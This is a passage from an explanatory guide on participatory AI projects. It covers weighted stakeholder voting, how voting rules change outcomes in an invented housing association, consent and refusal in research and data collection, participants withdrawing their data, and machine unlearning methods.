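3. The system added up the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, the option in position *k* on someone's list gets *m* − *k* points, so the last one gets nothing.
4. A member of staff saw the twelve highest-scoring organisations, along with how each group of participants had ranked them, and made the final choice.

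Some groups' votes counted for more than others'. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought a group's weight should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The system then divided each group's votes among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the eight recipient organisations had three.

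Participants justified this by pointing out that the staff ran the service and knew all of it. The weights were at least explicit, and people outside the staff had helped set them. But the people who ate the food had no votes. The researchers left out this group because its members generally knew nothing about how the food arrived, and because the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them instead, so the group with the least power was excluded before anyone discussed the weights.

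In a simulation, the researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, lowering the Gini index (0 if every organisation gets the same, 100 if one gets everything) from 68 to 42. The typical trip became slightly shorter, and more food went to poorer areas. Picking recipients at random would have lowered the index further, to 32, but without favouring poorer areas. The researchers compared the system only with the staff's past choices and with random ones, so the simulation does not show what a vote with different weights would have done.

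The display of each group's rankings showed where the groups disagreed. One volunteer learned from it that the staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organisation less. Her loss of trust is uncomfortable for the organisation, but it was based on accurate information.

Participants in such a vote can also choose only from the listed options. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the algorithmic assignment of students to argue that relying on individual preferences may hold back social justice, and that participation should let people express more than a ranking. Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine conflicting preferences. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) notes that most participatory methods remain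 tied to one setting.

### Twenty-four tenants and three criteria

Suppose that the invented housing association asks 24 tenants what should count most when two repair requests compete. The criteria are how long the tenant has waited, how hazardous the fault is, and how much more the repair will cost if the association leaves it. The tenants rank them as follows:

- 14 tenants put waiting time first, then hazard, then cost.
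- 2 tenants put hazard first, then waiting time, then cost.
- 8 tenants, all from the most dilapidated blocks, put hazard first, then cost, then waiting time.

The winner depends on how the association counts:

| Rule | Result from the same 24 rankings |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Waiting time wins, 14 to 10 |
| 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place | Hazard wins with 34 points; waiting time gets 30 and cost 8 |
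| The same kind of points count, with cost removed from the list | Waiting time wins, 14 to 10 |
| Most first choices, with double votes for the eight tenants | Hazard wins, 18 to 14 |
| Two-thirds majority (16 votes) | No winner, so the present system continues |

The tenants have the same views in every row, so the voting rule determines whether the 14 or the 10 hold power in each one.

Hazard wins on points because all 14 tenants in the majority put it second, while the eight put waiting time last. Including cost as an option changes the winner even though nobody ranked it first, so whoever decided to include it influenced the outcome. Tenants can also change the result by ranking tactically. If five of the 14 pretended to care least about hazard, it would drop to 29 points and waiting time would win.

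Each result is defensible. Fourteen out of 24 is a clear majority, and those tenants may feel cheated if a formula overrides their choice. But every tenant put hazard first or second, and a falling ceiling is worse than another week with a dripping tap. The best option is probably to take serious hazards out of the vote. The association could send someone to those the same day and let the tenants decide by majority how to order everything else.

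The association has to announce whichever rule it prefers before anyone fills in a ranking, because afterwards people can work out which rule produces the result they want. But the group still needs some way to choose the rule, and the same majority may win that vote as well. A rule chosen early may also suit the real question badly. Testing it on made-up rankings helps, because people can see who would win and lose before they know which side they are on. Unanimity would protect the eight, but it would also let one stubborn tenant hold up the other 23, and it can pressure a minority to give in.

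The tenants who lose the vote should be able to put their reasons in writing. Birhane and colleagues ask in question 8 how a process will allow for disagreement, and a written minority position is one of the easiest ways to do so. The eight tenants might explain that the association often closes their requests without fixing the fault. When they report it again, their waiting time starts from zero, so a ranking by waiting time would put them at the back of the queue. The data analyst can check this in the repair logs within a day, and some of the 14 might change their minds if they heard about the problem. The minority should therefore write down its reasons before the vote and revise them afterwards if it loses.

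A board can file such a statement and ignore it, and the statement may then mainly make the process look tolerant. The board should have to reply to it, and the analyst should report the model's errors separately for the dilapidated blocks. The tenants should also be able to leave their names off, because some of them may be criticising their neighbours.

On the six-person panel, one of the three tenant seats could go to someone whom those blocks choose. She should be free to leave the block vote, although she would then be disagreeing openly with the head of repairs. The engagement officer can also time how long each person speaks in a few meetings. In a meeting of eight people, an equal share of the speaking time is 12.5%, and a tenant who regularly gets 3% may soon stop coming. If the cards repeatedly mention damp while the minutes are all about the online portal, the loudest tenants have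 probably taken over the meeting.

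## Refusing to take part without harm

Some tenants on Millbrook have turned down the invitation and will not come to any meeting, however well the association runs it. Question 14, from Birhane and colleagues, covers direct and indirect harm from a refusal. A tenant is harmed directly if they say no and then wait longer for a boiler repair. Indirect harm can also reach people who were never asked. If most families in one block keep their records out of the data, the model may rank the whole block badly.

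### What consent rules protect

The baseline comes from research ethics. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or carry out. It requires researchers to tell people that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing will bring no penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to (45 CFR 46.116). In Europe, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data is valid only if freely given. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if someone cannot refuse without detriment, and it is unlikely to be free if the organisation asking clearly has more power than the person, as a public authority does.

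Both sets of rules leave gaps. A landlord may not slow down repairs to punish a refusal, because tenants are entitled to repairs, but a research team can limit a new app to people who join its study, because nobody is entitled to the app. The Common Rule also covers only research, and a housing association that buys software is usually not doing research as the rule defines it. The GDPR does apply to such purchases in Europe, but consent is only one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. A landlord can often rely on another, such as its "legitimate interests", and then does not have to ask tenants for consent.

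A tenant who declines the workshop may therefore still be in the five years of repair logs. Birhane and colleagues argue that people participate only if they know they are participating, so appearing in the logs does not make her a participant. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) describes the same problem with phones. Someone may switch off location tracking for social media but need it for a ride-hailing app, and companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gaps. The housing association should ask tenants separately about joining the meetings and about the use of their records. If it will use the records regardless of their answers, it should say so in the invitation.

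### When the person asking also decides

In 2009, the UK Border Agency began a pilot that used DNA and isotope tests to check where asylum seekers came from. *Informed Refusal* (Benjamin, 2016) uses the pilot as an example of a choice that was free mainly in name. Officially, applicants gave saliva, hair and nail samples voluntarily. But the written protocol let caseworkers count a refusal against an applicant's credibility, provided that there was other compelling evidence and the refusal was not the main reason for rejecting the claim. Geneticists and an isotope specialist objected that the tests could not establish nationality, so an applicant could have a good scientific reason to refuse and still lose credibility for refusing.

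Benjamin had no accounts from applicants who refused, only from people who spoke on their behalf. Applicants risked deportation, which would explain their silence, but without their accounts nobody can tell from the case how many refused or what happened to them.

On Millbrook, a housing officer who delivered the invitations by hand would be in a similar position to the caseworker, although the tenants have less to lose. The officer may not intend any harm, but when a transfer request arrives, could remember that the tenant was unhelpful. A community organisation can create the same problem. The tenants' association fills half the places, so its secretary will know who turned her down, and some of those people may rely on her for help with forms.

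*The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023), a set of principles by ten scholars, warns that "Not everyone can safely refuse or opt out without consequence or further harm." It also calls for consent to be enthusiastic as well as free, informed, specific and reversible. Requiring enthusiasm is too strict for repair records, since a tenant can sensibly agree to share them without caring much either way. But if many volunteers seem reluctant, an organiser should still wonder what they thought would happen if they declined.

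*Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) cites research in which even minor burdens made people less likely to opt out of data collection, including people who had said they wanted privacy. It also describes face scans at American airports. US citizens may decline, but airlines usually do not tell them this, and those who decline go through private screening that takes longer. Non-citizens cannot decline.

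The association could have the local law centre send the invitations and keep the replies. Not replying would count as declining, so nobody would have to refuse in person, and the form would not ask for a reason. To guard against reprisals, the law centre's caseworker reviews any action against a participant's tenancy, and this review would have to cover people who decline as well. After six months, the law centre could compare repair times for tenants who joined and tenants who did not, and give the association only the averages. Under this arrangement, the association could not chase people who don't reply.

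### Information for people who may say no

Consent forms usually explain a project to get a signature. Benjamin proposes "informed refusal" as the counterpart of informed consent. An institution that practises it expects that people may well decline when it informs them, and makes declining safe. It also listens to their concerns long before it starts recruiting. This matters because a request from someone in authority can feel like advice to say yes. In a 1993 study that Benjamin cites, 38% of patients who had joined clinical trials said they had done so to comply with their doctor's request.

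People who are thinking of refusing need to know who will learn of their answer, whether the service they receive will change, whether the project will use their data anyway, and whether they can still object to the tool itself. Recruitment leaflets often leave this information out.

Individual consent can also fail to protect a group from harm. In 2010, the journal *Nature* published the genomes of four Khoisan people from southern Africa and of Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Three university ethics boards had approved the study, the Namibian health ministry had issued a permit, and every participant had consented in writing or on video. But the researchers had not approached the councils that represent the San, one of the Khoisan peoples. When a San person at a public meeting asked why, a team member answered that the researchers had followed the established consent protocol.

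That answer did not address the complaint. San leaders objected, among other things, to the label "hunter-gatherers", which carries a stigma for all San, including those who had never met the researchers. Four people could not accept or refuse that stigma on everyone's behalf. Ethics boards cannot easily catch such harm. Under the Common Rule, for instance, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study.

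Asking a council first also has drawbacks. Its members may be out of touch with the group, or may stop someone who wants to take part. A team can reduce the second problem by agreeing with the council in advance which matters concern the whole group, such as labels and publishing group results, and leaving the rest to individuals.

### BizChat

BizChat is an AI tool that helps small business owners write the business plans they need for grants and loans. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes how the researchers introduced it through four workshops at a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh between January and August 2025. Each user saw three buttons, for opting in to the study, opting out and learning more. People who opted out could still use the whole tool and attend the workshops, and the researchers left their data out of the study. Users could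 also change their choice later.

Of the 48 users, 30 opted in to the study and 18 opted out, so more than a third of the people who wanted the tool did not join. If the researchers had made joining a condition of using the tool, those 18 would have had to join or give up the tool, and any who joined would have looked like willing participants. The researchers had no comparison group with that condition, so the figures cannot show how many would have joined. The figures also don't show why people chose as they did, and some may have just clicked whichever button closed the window.

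This approach left the researchers with less data. They also let people who had opted in skip the surveys, and received only 10 responses to the first and 4 to the second. Four responses are far too few to show whether BizChat made its users more confident, so the researchers relied mainly on usage logs and ten interviews.

The publicity for the workshops was less careful. It emphasised business planning and played down AI, because the researchers knew from earlier work that a focus on AI made some business owners anxious. Several participants said it had not been clear that the workshop would involve AI. One of them, a writer who had political, environmental and creative reasons for never opening ChatGPT, objected that this made AI seem normal. Romero Lauro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made informed refusal harder, and recommend stating AI's role from the start.

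Opting out of the study also did not stop the commercial AI models that wrote the plans from processing a person's business idea. The buttons let people choose whether to join the study, but did not cover the separate choices of whether to use AI and whether to let a company's model process their ideas.

The housing association could copy this separation by giving every tenant the new reporting form and the same repairs, whether or not they take part. If nobody declines, the association should suspect that tenants are afraid to. At the makerspace, 18 people declined, and a jeweller there has less reason to fear a researcher than a tenant has to fear a landlord.

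### Four facets of refusal

Refusals differ in what they cost and what they can change. Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, describe them from the standpoint of the people who refuse, using four facets:

- **Autonomy:** how the refusal accounts for the interests of individuals and groups.
- **Time:** whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm.
- **Power:** how far it makes change possible.
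- **Cost:** whether it can reduce or redistribute the penalties that refusers face.

In 2014, the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep companies from learning that she was pregnant. Zong recounts that Vertesi paid for everything in cash, built a phone from open-source hardware, and shared files with her family on their own servers. She asked friends and relatives not to mention her children online, and "unfriended" a family member who had not realised that companies can see private messages.

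One family made this decision autonomously, although it depended on the cooperation of everyone they knew. Vertesi timed it well by acting before companies had the data, so she had nothing to take back. Her refusal had little power, because the companies did not have to change anything and the next pregnant woman would have to start from scratch. The burden on Vertesi and her family was heavy, and someone without her money and technical skill could not have done the same.

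A group sometimes has more power to refuse than an individual does, and refusing can burden each member less. In Canada, researchers had carried out nutrition experiments on Indigenous children without consent, leading to deaths, and had used blood samples for other studies without permission. In 1998, First Nations set out the principles of ownership, control, access and possession of their data, known as OCAP. They then designed and governed their own health survey, which now informs health policy. This refusal gave households that distrust government researchers an alternative they did not have to build themselves. However, such an institution takes years to set up, and Zong notes that some Canadian legislation still conflicts with OCAP.

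### Refusing the terms

Māori speakers also refused as a group to share 300 hours of recordings with companies. They had made the recordings in 2018 as part of the Te Hiku project for their language, te reo Māori. According to Birhane and colleagues, the collection was large enough to build spell-checkers, grammar assistants and speech recognition. The open-data movement pressed the speakers to share it, but they argued that this would let people with no connection to the language shape its future.

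The community adopted protocols for data sovereignty, meaning a people's right to control data that come from them. Māori must build any technology that uses the recordings, and it must benefit Māori people first. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the project, later wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence allows outsiders access only if they respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori.

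The speakers had shown that they wanted language technology, but they refused the usual terms for it. One drawback of their approach is that a speaker who would gladly share the whole collection cannot decide that alone. The approach worked partly because the community could build its own tools. A group with no engineers could protect its recordings in the same way but might get no speech recognition.

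Individuals can also object to a project's assumptions about them. *Not for me* is a 2016 study by Jenny Waycott and colleagues of older adults who chose not to take part in a technology project meant to relieve social isolation. Birhane and colleagues mention the study and count abstaining as a form of participation. A team that listed these people only as missing participants could overlook that they may not have felt isolated, or may have wanted another kind of company.

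*Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) describes older Korean immigrants who bypass recommendation algorithms by sending each other links through the messaging app KakaoTalk and discussing what they find at senior centres. When language keeps them from using a service, the study attributes the problem to the service's design rather than a lack of skill. The association's reply form could include an optional line for comments, which the law centre would pass on without names. The comments might show that some tenants refused only because the letter was in English.

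### When a group goes missing from the data

Suppose the association asks 1,000 tenants, 200 of whom belong to a minority, whether it may train the model on their repair records. Half of the minority tenants refuse, and so do a tenth of the others. That leaves 100 minority tenants and 720 others, so the minority's share of the data falls from 20% to about 12%. Although everybody chose freely and nobody lost a benefit, the model now has half as many minority tenants to learn from, and it may serve all 200 worse, including the 100 who agreed.

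An analyst can correct the share by giving each minority record more weight. This works only if the people who agreed resemble those who refused. They may not, for instance if tenants in the worst flats are also the most afraid of attracting the landlord's attention. In this invented case, 60 minority homes have serious damp, but only 15 of those households agree:

| | Minority | Others | Minority share |
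|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Tenants who agree | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Homes with serious damp | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Damp homes in the data | 15 | 72 | 17% |
| Damp homes after weighting | 30 | 80 | 27% |

The weighting restores the minority to 20% of the data, but the analyst still sees only half of its damp homes.

Zong describes a similar trap in facial recognition. Californians can ask companies to remove their pictures from training data. If people of colour do so more often, the system may become worse at telling them apart. If they leave their pictures in, they help improve a system that police or immigration officers may use against them.

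The association can begin by publishing how uncertain it is about the model's miss rate. If the model misses 3 of the 15 damp homes in a test, the miss rate is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The board should see that range before it votes. Publishing it is honest but doesn't help a tenant whose request the model ranks too low.

Not using the model on the missing group helps more. The landlord should not sort callers by ethnicity to do this, because that would mean labelling everyone and might break discrimination law. Instead, it can let any tenant choose to have a call handler assess their request, and make that the default for everyone who refused.

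The association then has to reserve some same-day visits for the call handlers, or the model's list could use them all. Reserving visits in proportion to the number of tenants who refused would set aside too few. Those 180 tenants are 18% of the total, but if the other tenants refused regardless of damp, the 180 live in 53 of the 140 damp homes, or 38%.

The association cannot tell from its own data how many cases of damp the model is missing. The minority tenants might be willing to survey their homes themselves and share only the number of damp flats in each block, which would give the association that figure. These totals could not be used to train a model to rank individual requests. The tenants should keep control of the survey and be free to withhold any total small enough to identify one household.

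Some tools don't need personal data. Sutherland and colleagues describe Pollution Reporter, a 2019 app from a University of Toronto lab co-led by Indigenous researchers. The app collects no data about its users. People who live near the oil refineries and chemical plants of Sarnia, Ontario, can use it to link health harms to particular companies without proving that they are ill themselves.

A project team may try to fix this by pressing the missing people to join, visiting them repeatedly or warning them that the model will serve them badly if they stay out. The warning may be true, but it makes them responsible for a defect in a tool they did not ask for. Pressure can also make the data less complete, because a tenant who signs up unwillingly may stop reporting damp.

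When few members of a group agree to take part, institutions often blame the group's "distrust". Benjamin argues that institutions should instead ask whether they deserve to be trusted. She cites a young African American doctor who was invited to help lead a study and concluded that the senior researcher mainly wanted a Black face to reassure the community. If persuasion fails, organisations may turn to people who are less able to refuse. Zong gives the example of Google, which targeted homeless people when it needed images of faces for facial recognition.

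The association can fairly ask again if it has changed something. For example, if tenants refused because the staff who handle evictions could see the records, the association could block that access, tell everyone, and repeat the invitation once.

### Whether refusal blocks useful research

A researcher could object that valuable work will fail if refusing is this easy. This does happen, as in the BizChat study, which received four survey responses. The stakes are higher in other cases. Benjamin observed an American programme that stored umbilical cord blood for transplants. Black families affected by sickle cell disease joined at a lower rate than the mostly Asian American families affected by thalassemia, another blood disorder, and the research director wanted to know why the Black families would refuse a lifesaving treatment. If a group stays out of research on its own disease, treatments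 may arrive later or suit its members less well, including patients who had no part in the refusal.

But many people who refuse are not against the research. At the clinic next door, a grandmother named Sethe Hart turned down every study that staff proposed for her granddaughter, including one that would have required her to give the girl all the medicines at home. She still thought it was fine to spend taxes on research that might cure the disease. San council members asked geneticists for university training, a share of the benefits, and a requirement that later researchers ask for consent again before reusing the data. The geneticists doubted that they could enforce this requirement once the data were public. That last request conflicts with open science, so one side would have to give something up.

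Some data have to be nearly complete. Health officials could miss an outbreak if a register of infectious diseases left out everyone who preferred not to appear. In such cases, a legislature can make reporting compulsory, after a public debate and with safeguards. A project team has no such authority, and it should not keep pressing people until they agree to take part.

Benjamin also warns against treating refusal as good in itself, because people can refuse only what someone has offered them. A tenant who has waited three years for someone to look at her damp wall may see the call handlers' queue as one more way of being ignored. The association should let her join later if she changes her mind.

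The objection is fairly weak for a repairs model. The association can still inspect flats with the tenants' permission and ask its plumbers what they see. If so many tenants refuse that the model cannot rank requests reliably, the board can spend the money on the two extra plumbers instead, which requires no training data.

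## Withdrawing after data have been given

The second half of question 14, from Birhane and colleagues, is about people who withdraw after they have contributed. A tenant who declines the invitation leaves very little behind, but one who withdraws after three meetings may already be on a recording. She may also have handed over photographs of her damp wall and helped decide what the ranking should treat as urgent.

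Many consent forms deal with this in one line: "You can withdraw at any time." But there are at least six things she might want back:

- her time at future meetings
- recordings and transcripts of what she said
- the raw data she supplied
- copies of any dataset the team has released
- whatever a model has learned from her data
- conclusions that a group reached with her help

A participant can stop attending at any time but can rarely undo a published conclusion. The team should therefore make a separate promise, with its own deadline, about each thing a participant might want to withdraw.

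### What the law guarantees

Under the US Common Rule, people can stop taking part in research at any time without penalty. In 2010, HHS, the US health department, explained how this applies to studies it conducts or supports. When someone withdraws completely, researchers must stop contacting them, observing their private behaviour, and collecting identifiable information about them from other sources, such as medical or school records. But researchers may keep the data they already hold, including names, and continue analysing them in the ways an ethics board approved. They may delete the data if the person asks, but the rules don't require them to.

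In clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, researchers have to keep the data collected before a participant withdraws, because deleting them could make the results invalid. If 20 out of 100 patients quit because a drug made them ill, deleting their records would make the drug look safe. The same could happen on Millbrook. If the tenants whose emergencies the ranking had missed left the pilot and withdrew their records, the miss rate would fall even though the model had not improved.

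People may also want to leave only part of a study. HHS gives the example of a cancer patient who stops an experimental treatment after two of six cycles because of side effects, but may still agree to follow-up scans. A tenant might leave the panel but let the association keep using her repair records, or stay on the panel but withdraw the records.

European law gives people more control over data they have already given. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, they can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. If a tenant agreed by ticking a box, the association can't require her to write a letter to withdraw. However, anything the association lawfully did with her data before she withdrew remains lawful. Article 17 adds a right to erasure, which applies, for example, when someone has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using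 the data.

If the association relied on its legitimate interests, the tenant has no consent to withdraw. She has to object under Article 21 instead, and the association may refuse if it can show compelling reasons.

The right to erasure has an exception for research, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets narrowly. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, let researchers use the exception only if they have adopted appropriate safeguards and erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Erasing one household's data out of 6,000 would rarely do that, but erasing one speaker's data from a dataset of eight might.

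The exception also covers only scientific research, and a landlord's purchase of ranking software probably does not qualify. That limit may change, because the European Commission has proposed writing a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). Science Europe was still asking for amendments ahead of negotiations in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026. A broad definition could let more organisations refuse erasure. The UK has already adopted one in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial research.

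### Recordings, transcripts and raw data

A recording of a meeting captures several people at once. If the team cuts one tenant's words from the transcript, her neighbours' replies lose their context, and a reader can often guess from them what she said. Removing her voice from the recording is even harder when people talk over each other. The team can let each person strike out their own passages within two weeks, then delete the recording and keep only a transcript without names. After that, it can still leave her quotations out of anything it hasn't published.

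Raw data are easy to delete if the team knows where all the copies are, including any on the supplier's server, in a backup or on an analyst's laptop. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that erases someone's data must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. To do this, it needs to have kept a list of recipients.

Privacy and withdrawal can also conflict. An analyst who removes every name and address protects the tenants, but can no longer find the records of a tenant who wants to leave. The local law centre could hold a file that links each tenant to a code number and destroy it on a date that everyone knows in advance. Until then, a tenant can have her records deleted without the analyst learning who she is.

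Some teams instead let people withdraw "until we anonymise the data", but this does not give participants a clear deadline, whereas a calendar date does. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, describes draft EDPB guidelines from 2026 that take the same approach, under which the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The repair logs might be anonymous for the supplier while the association can still match every job to a flat.

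### Copies of a released dataset

A team that has published a dataset for anyone to download no longer knows who has it. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, for face recognition research and took it down in 2019. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers continued to use it through copies and derived datasets.

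Article 17 of the GDPR helps only a little. If an organisation has to erase someone's data after making the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that the person has asked for erasure. What counts as reasonable depends on the cost and the available technology, and a message does little if the organisation doesn't know who downloaded the data.

Dosemagen, in *When participation becomes raw material*, describes a similar loss of control over environmental data that communities collect themselves. Such data used to stay fairly close to the people who gathered them and the claims they wanted to make. Once the data are in an AI model, communities often have no clear way to know how others will interpret or use them. Dosemagen wants communities to treat consent as ongoing and to have data-sharing agreements that settle who controls access, when and how.

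A team can keep some control by giving out numbered versions of the data on request. Each recipient signs an agreement to replace an old version within, say, 60 days of a new one. The team can't check that everyone complies, but it knows whom to contact. This arrangement puts off some legitimate users and conflicts with a project's aim of making its data as open as possible, if it has one. The housing association has an easier option because it can publish only totals for each block, leaving out any small enough to identify a household, without releasing individual records.

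### What a trained model keeps

Deleting a tenant's records does not change a model already trained on them. Training adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, a little in response to each record, so the analyst can't point to the part that came from hers.

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain them by querying it. A small model that ranks repairs might pass that test, but a language model trained on transcripts of the meetings might reproduce what a tenant said about her illness.

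If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase some of the data, the whole dataset or the model itself. In deciding whether an order is proportionate, the regulator may consider whether retraining the model would be enough. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete those photographs and the face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

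It is less clear what must happen to a model that a team trained lawfully before anyone withdrew. The EDPB's opinion does not resolve this, because the Irish regulator had asked about anonymity, legitimate interests and unlawful training. A court in Cologne did not resolve it either when, in May 2025, it refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court took into account that users could object before their posts went into the training data.

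Participants are therefore in the strongest position before training starts. The EDPB suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using them, so that people can exercise their rights. It also suggests letting people opt out unconditionally and honouring erasure requests even when Article 17 does not require it. The housing association already has such a gap, because it exports the logs at the end of June and the supplier trains the model in September. A reminder in July would give tenants time to withdraw before training starts.

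If the project builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually trained by another organisation, a tenant can take back even less. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for almost every use, and that any application built on it inherits its limitations. The project team can delete the material it added, but not posts by the same tenant that the model's developer may have collected from the web.

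### Retraining from scratch, or only in part

Machine unlearning methods are intended to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The benchmark is a model retrained from scratch without those data. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, distinguish exact methods, which remove all influence of the data and mostly rely on retraining, from approximate methods, which aim to come close to that result with less computation.

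Large models can be too expensive to retrain for every withdrawal. The best-known exact method reduces the cost by planning for deletions before training. It is called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), and Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described it in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). It has four parts:

1. The developer divides the training data into *S* separate parts, called shards.
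2. The developer trains one model on each shard, without using any of the others.
3. Within a shard, training proceeds in slices, and the developer saves the model before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, all the models give a prediction, and the system combines them, for instance by majority vote.

When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held their data, because the other models were never trained on it. Retraining starts from the version saved just before the slice containing their data was added. In the researchers' tests, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

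How much work SISA saves depends on how many people leave. Suppose *k* people withdraw, and each is equally likely to be in any of the *S* shards. The chance that one departure misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/*S*. The chance that all *k* departures miss it is (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*, so the shard loses at least one person with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. Adding this up over all the shards gives the expected number to retrain:

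*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With 20 shards, the numbers are:

| People who withdraw together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

The last column ignores the slices, which would reduce retraining a little further. SISA works well when a few people leave for personal reasons. But if tenants vote at a meeting to pull out and 60 households withdraw at once, the developer has to retrain almost everything.

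The formula also assumes that all of a person's data are in the same shard. The association's logs hold about 100,000 requests from 6,000 homes, or roughly 17 per home. If an analyst assigned each request to a shard at random, a single household's withdrawal would affect about 12 of the 20 shards.

A developer who expects certain people to leave together can put them in the same shard. With 300 households in each shard, all 60 could fit in one, and the developer would retrain only 5% of the system. But someone has to guess in advance who might leave, and tenants may not like being on a landlord's list of likely objectors.

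Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves each model with less data to learn from. The association's five years of logs include about 3,000 real emergencies. Dividing them among 20 shards would give each model about 150, which may be too few for it to recognise unusual emergencies.

The housing association probably needs none of this. A ranking model trained on 100,000 requests is small enough that an ordinary computer could probably retrain it in minutes or hours. Most of the cost would be the supplier's fee and the analyst's time for repeating the tests. The association can't change the type of model under its licence, but it can insist on a fixed price for retraining before it orders the add-on in May. Many participatory projects use models of this size, so a team should find out what full retraining costs before it tells people that their data can't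 be removed.

### What approximate methods leave behind

In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the parameters of the finished model. One method, called gradient ascent, reverses the training step to make the model worse at reproducing the answers being removed. Another trains the model on random answers to the same questions. These methods take much less computation than retraining a large language model, but recent tests have found that the information is often still in the model.

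Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how well unlearning survives compression in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They stored the parameters of language models at lower precision, which developers often do to save memory. After unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often erased the change.

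Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested whether an item's influence can be removed from a model when the data also contain near-copies of it. They built three image datasets and one question-and-answer dataset, each containing several near-copies of the items to be removed. For image models, they tried to reconstruct the removed picture from the model. For language models, they measured how closely the answers still matched the original ones. Most methods did not fully remove the item's influence, because the model had learned much the same thing from the near-copies. On image models, even retraining from scratch left some of that influence. Adding techniques that make training more robust improved the results.

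Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning often fails to meet its own definition, but that definition seems too strict as a standard for withdrawal. If two neighbours report the same leak and one of them leaves, a model retrained without her report can still learn about the leak from the other neighbour's, which that neighbour is entitled to keep in. Before a tenant joins, the team should tell her that it can promise to train a model without her records, but can't promise that nobody will be able to infer anything about her flat from the flat next door. The datasets in the study were also designed to contain many near-copies, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary data.

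A team that uses an approximate method should promise only to try to reduce the influence of someone's data, and should tell people how it tests the result. Researchers often use a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. A failed attack is good evidence that the method worked, but a better attack might still succeed.

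### Designs that keep contributors' data separate

Developers can also make withdrawal easier by storing some data separately instead of training on it. SILO, a language model that Sewon Min and colleagues presented in 2023, was trained only on text that was out of copyright or permissively licensed. Books and news under stricter terms stayed in a separate store, which the model searched while producing text. If a publisher objected, the developers could delete its text from the store without retraining the model. On kinds of text that SILO's training had barely covered, access to the store closed about 90% of the performance gap between SILO and a model trained on a broader collection.

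Laguna and colleagues apply a similar idea to images. One use they mention is clinical studies in which patients withdraw consent. Their system, MUNKEY, keeps a separate memory entry for each training image, and the developer deletes the entry when someone withdraws. This takes almost no time and doesn't require the original image. In their tests, MUNKEY did better than methods that alter a finished model. But the shared part of the model was also trained on the withdrawn images, and the researchers acknowledge that their design encourages separation but doesn't formally guarantee it.

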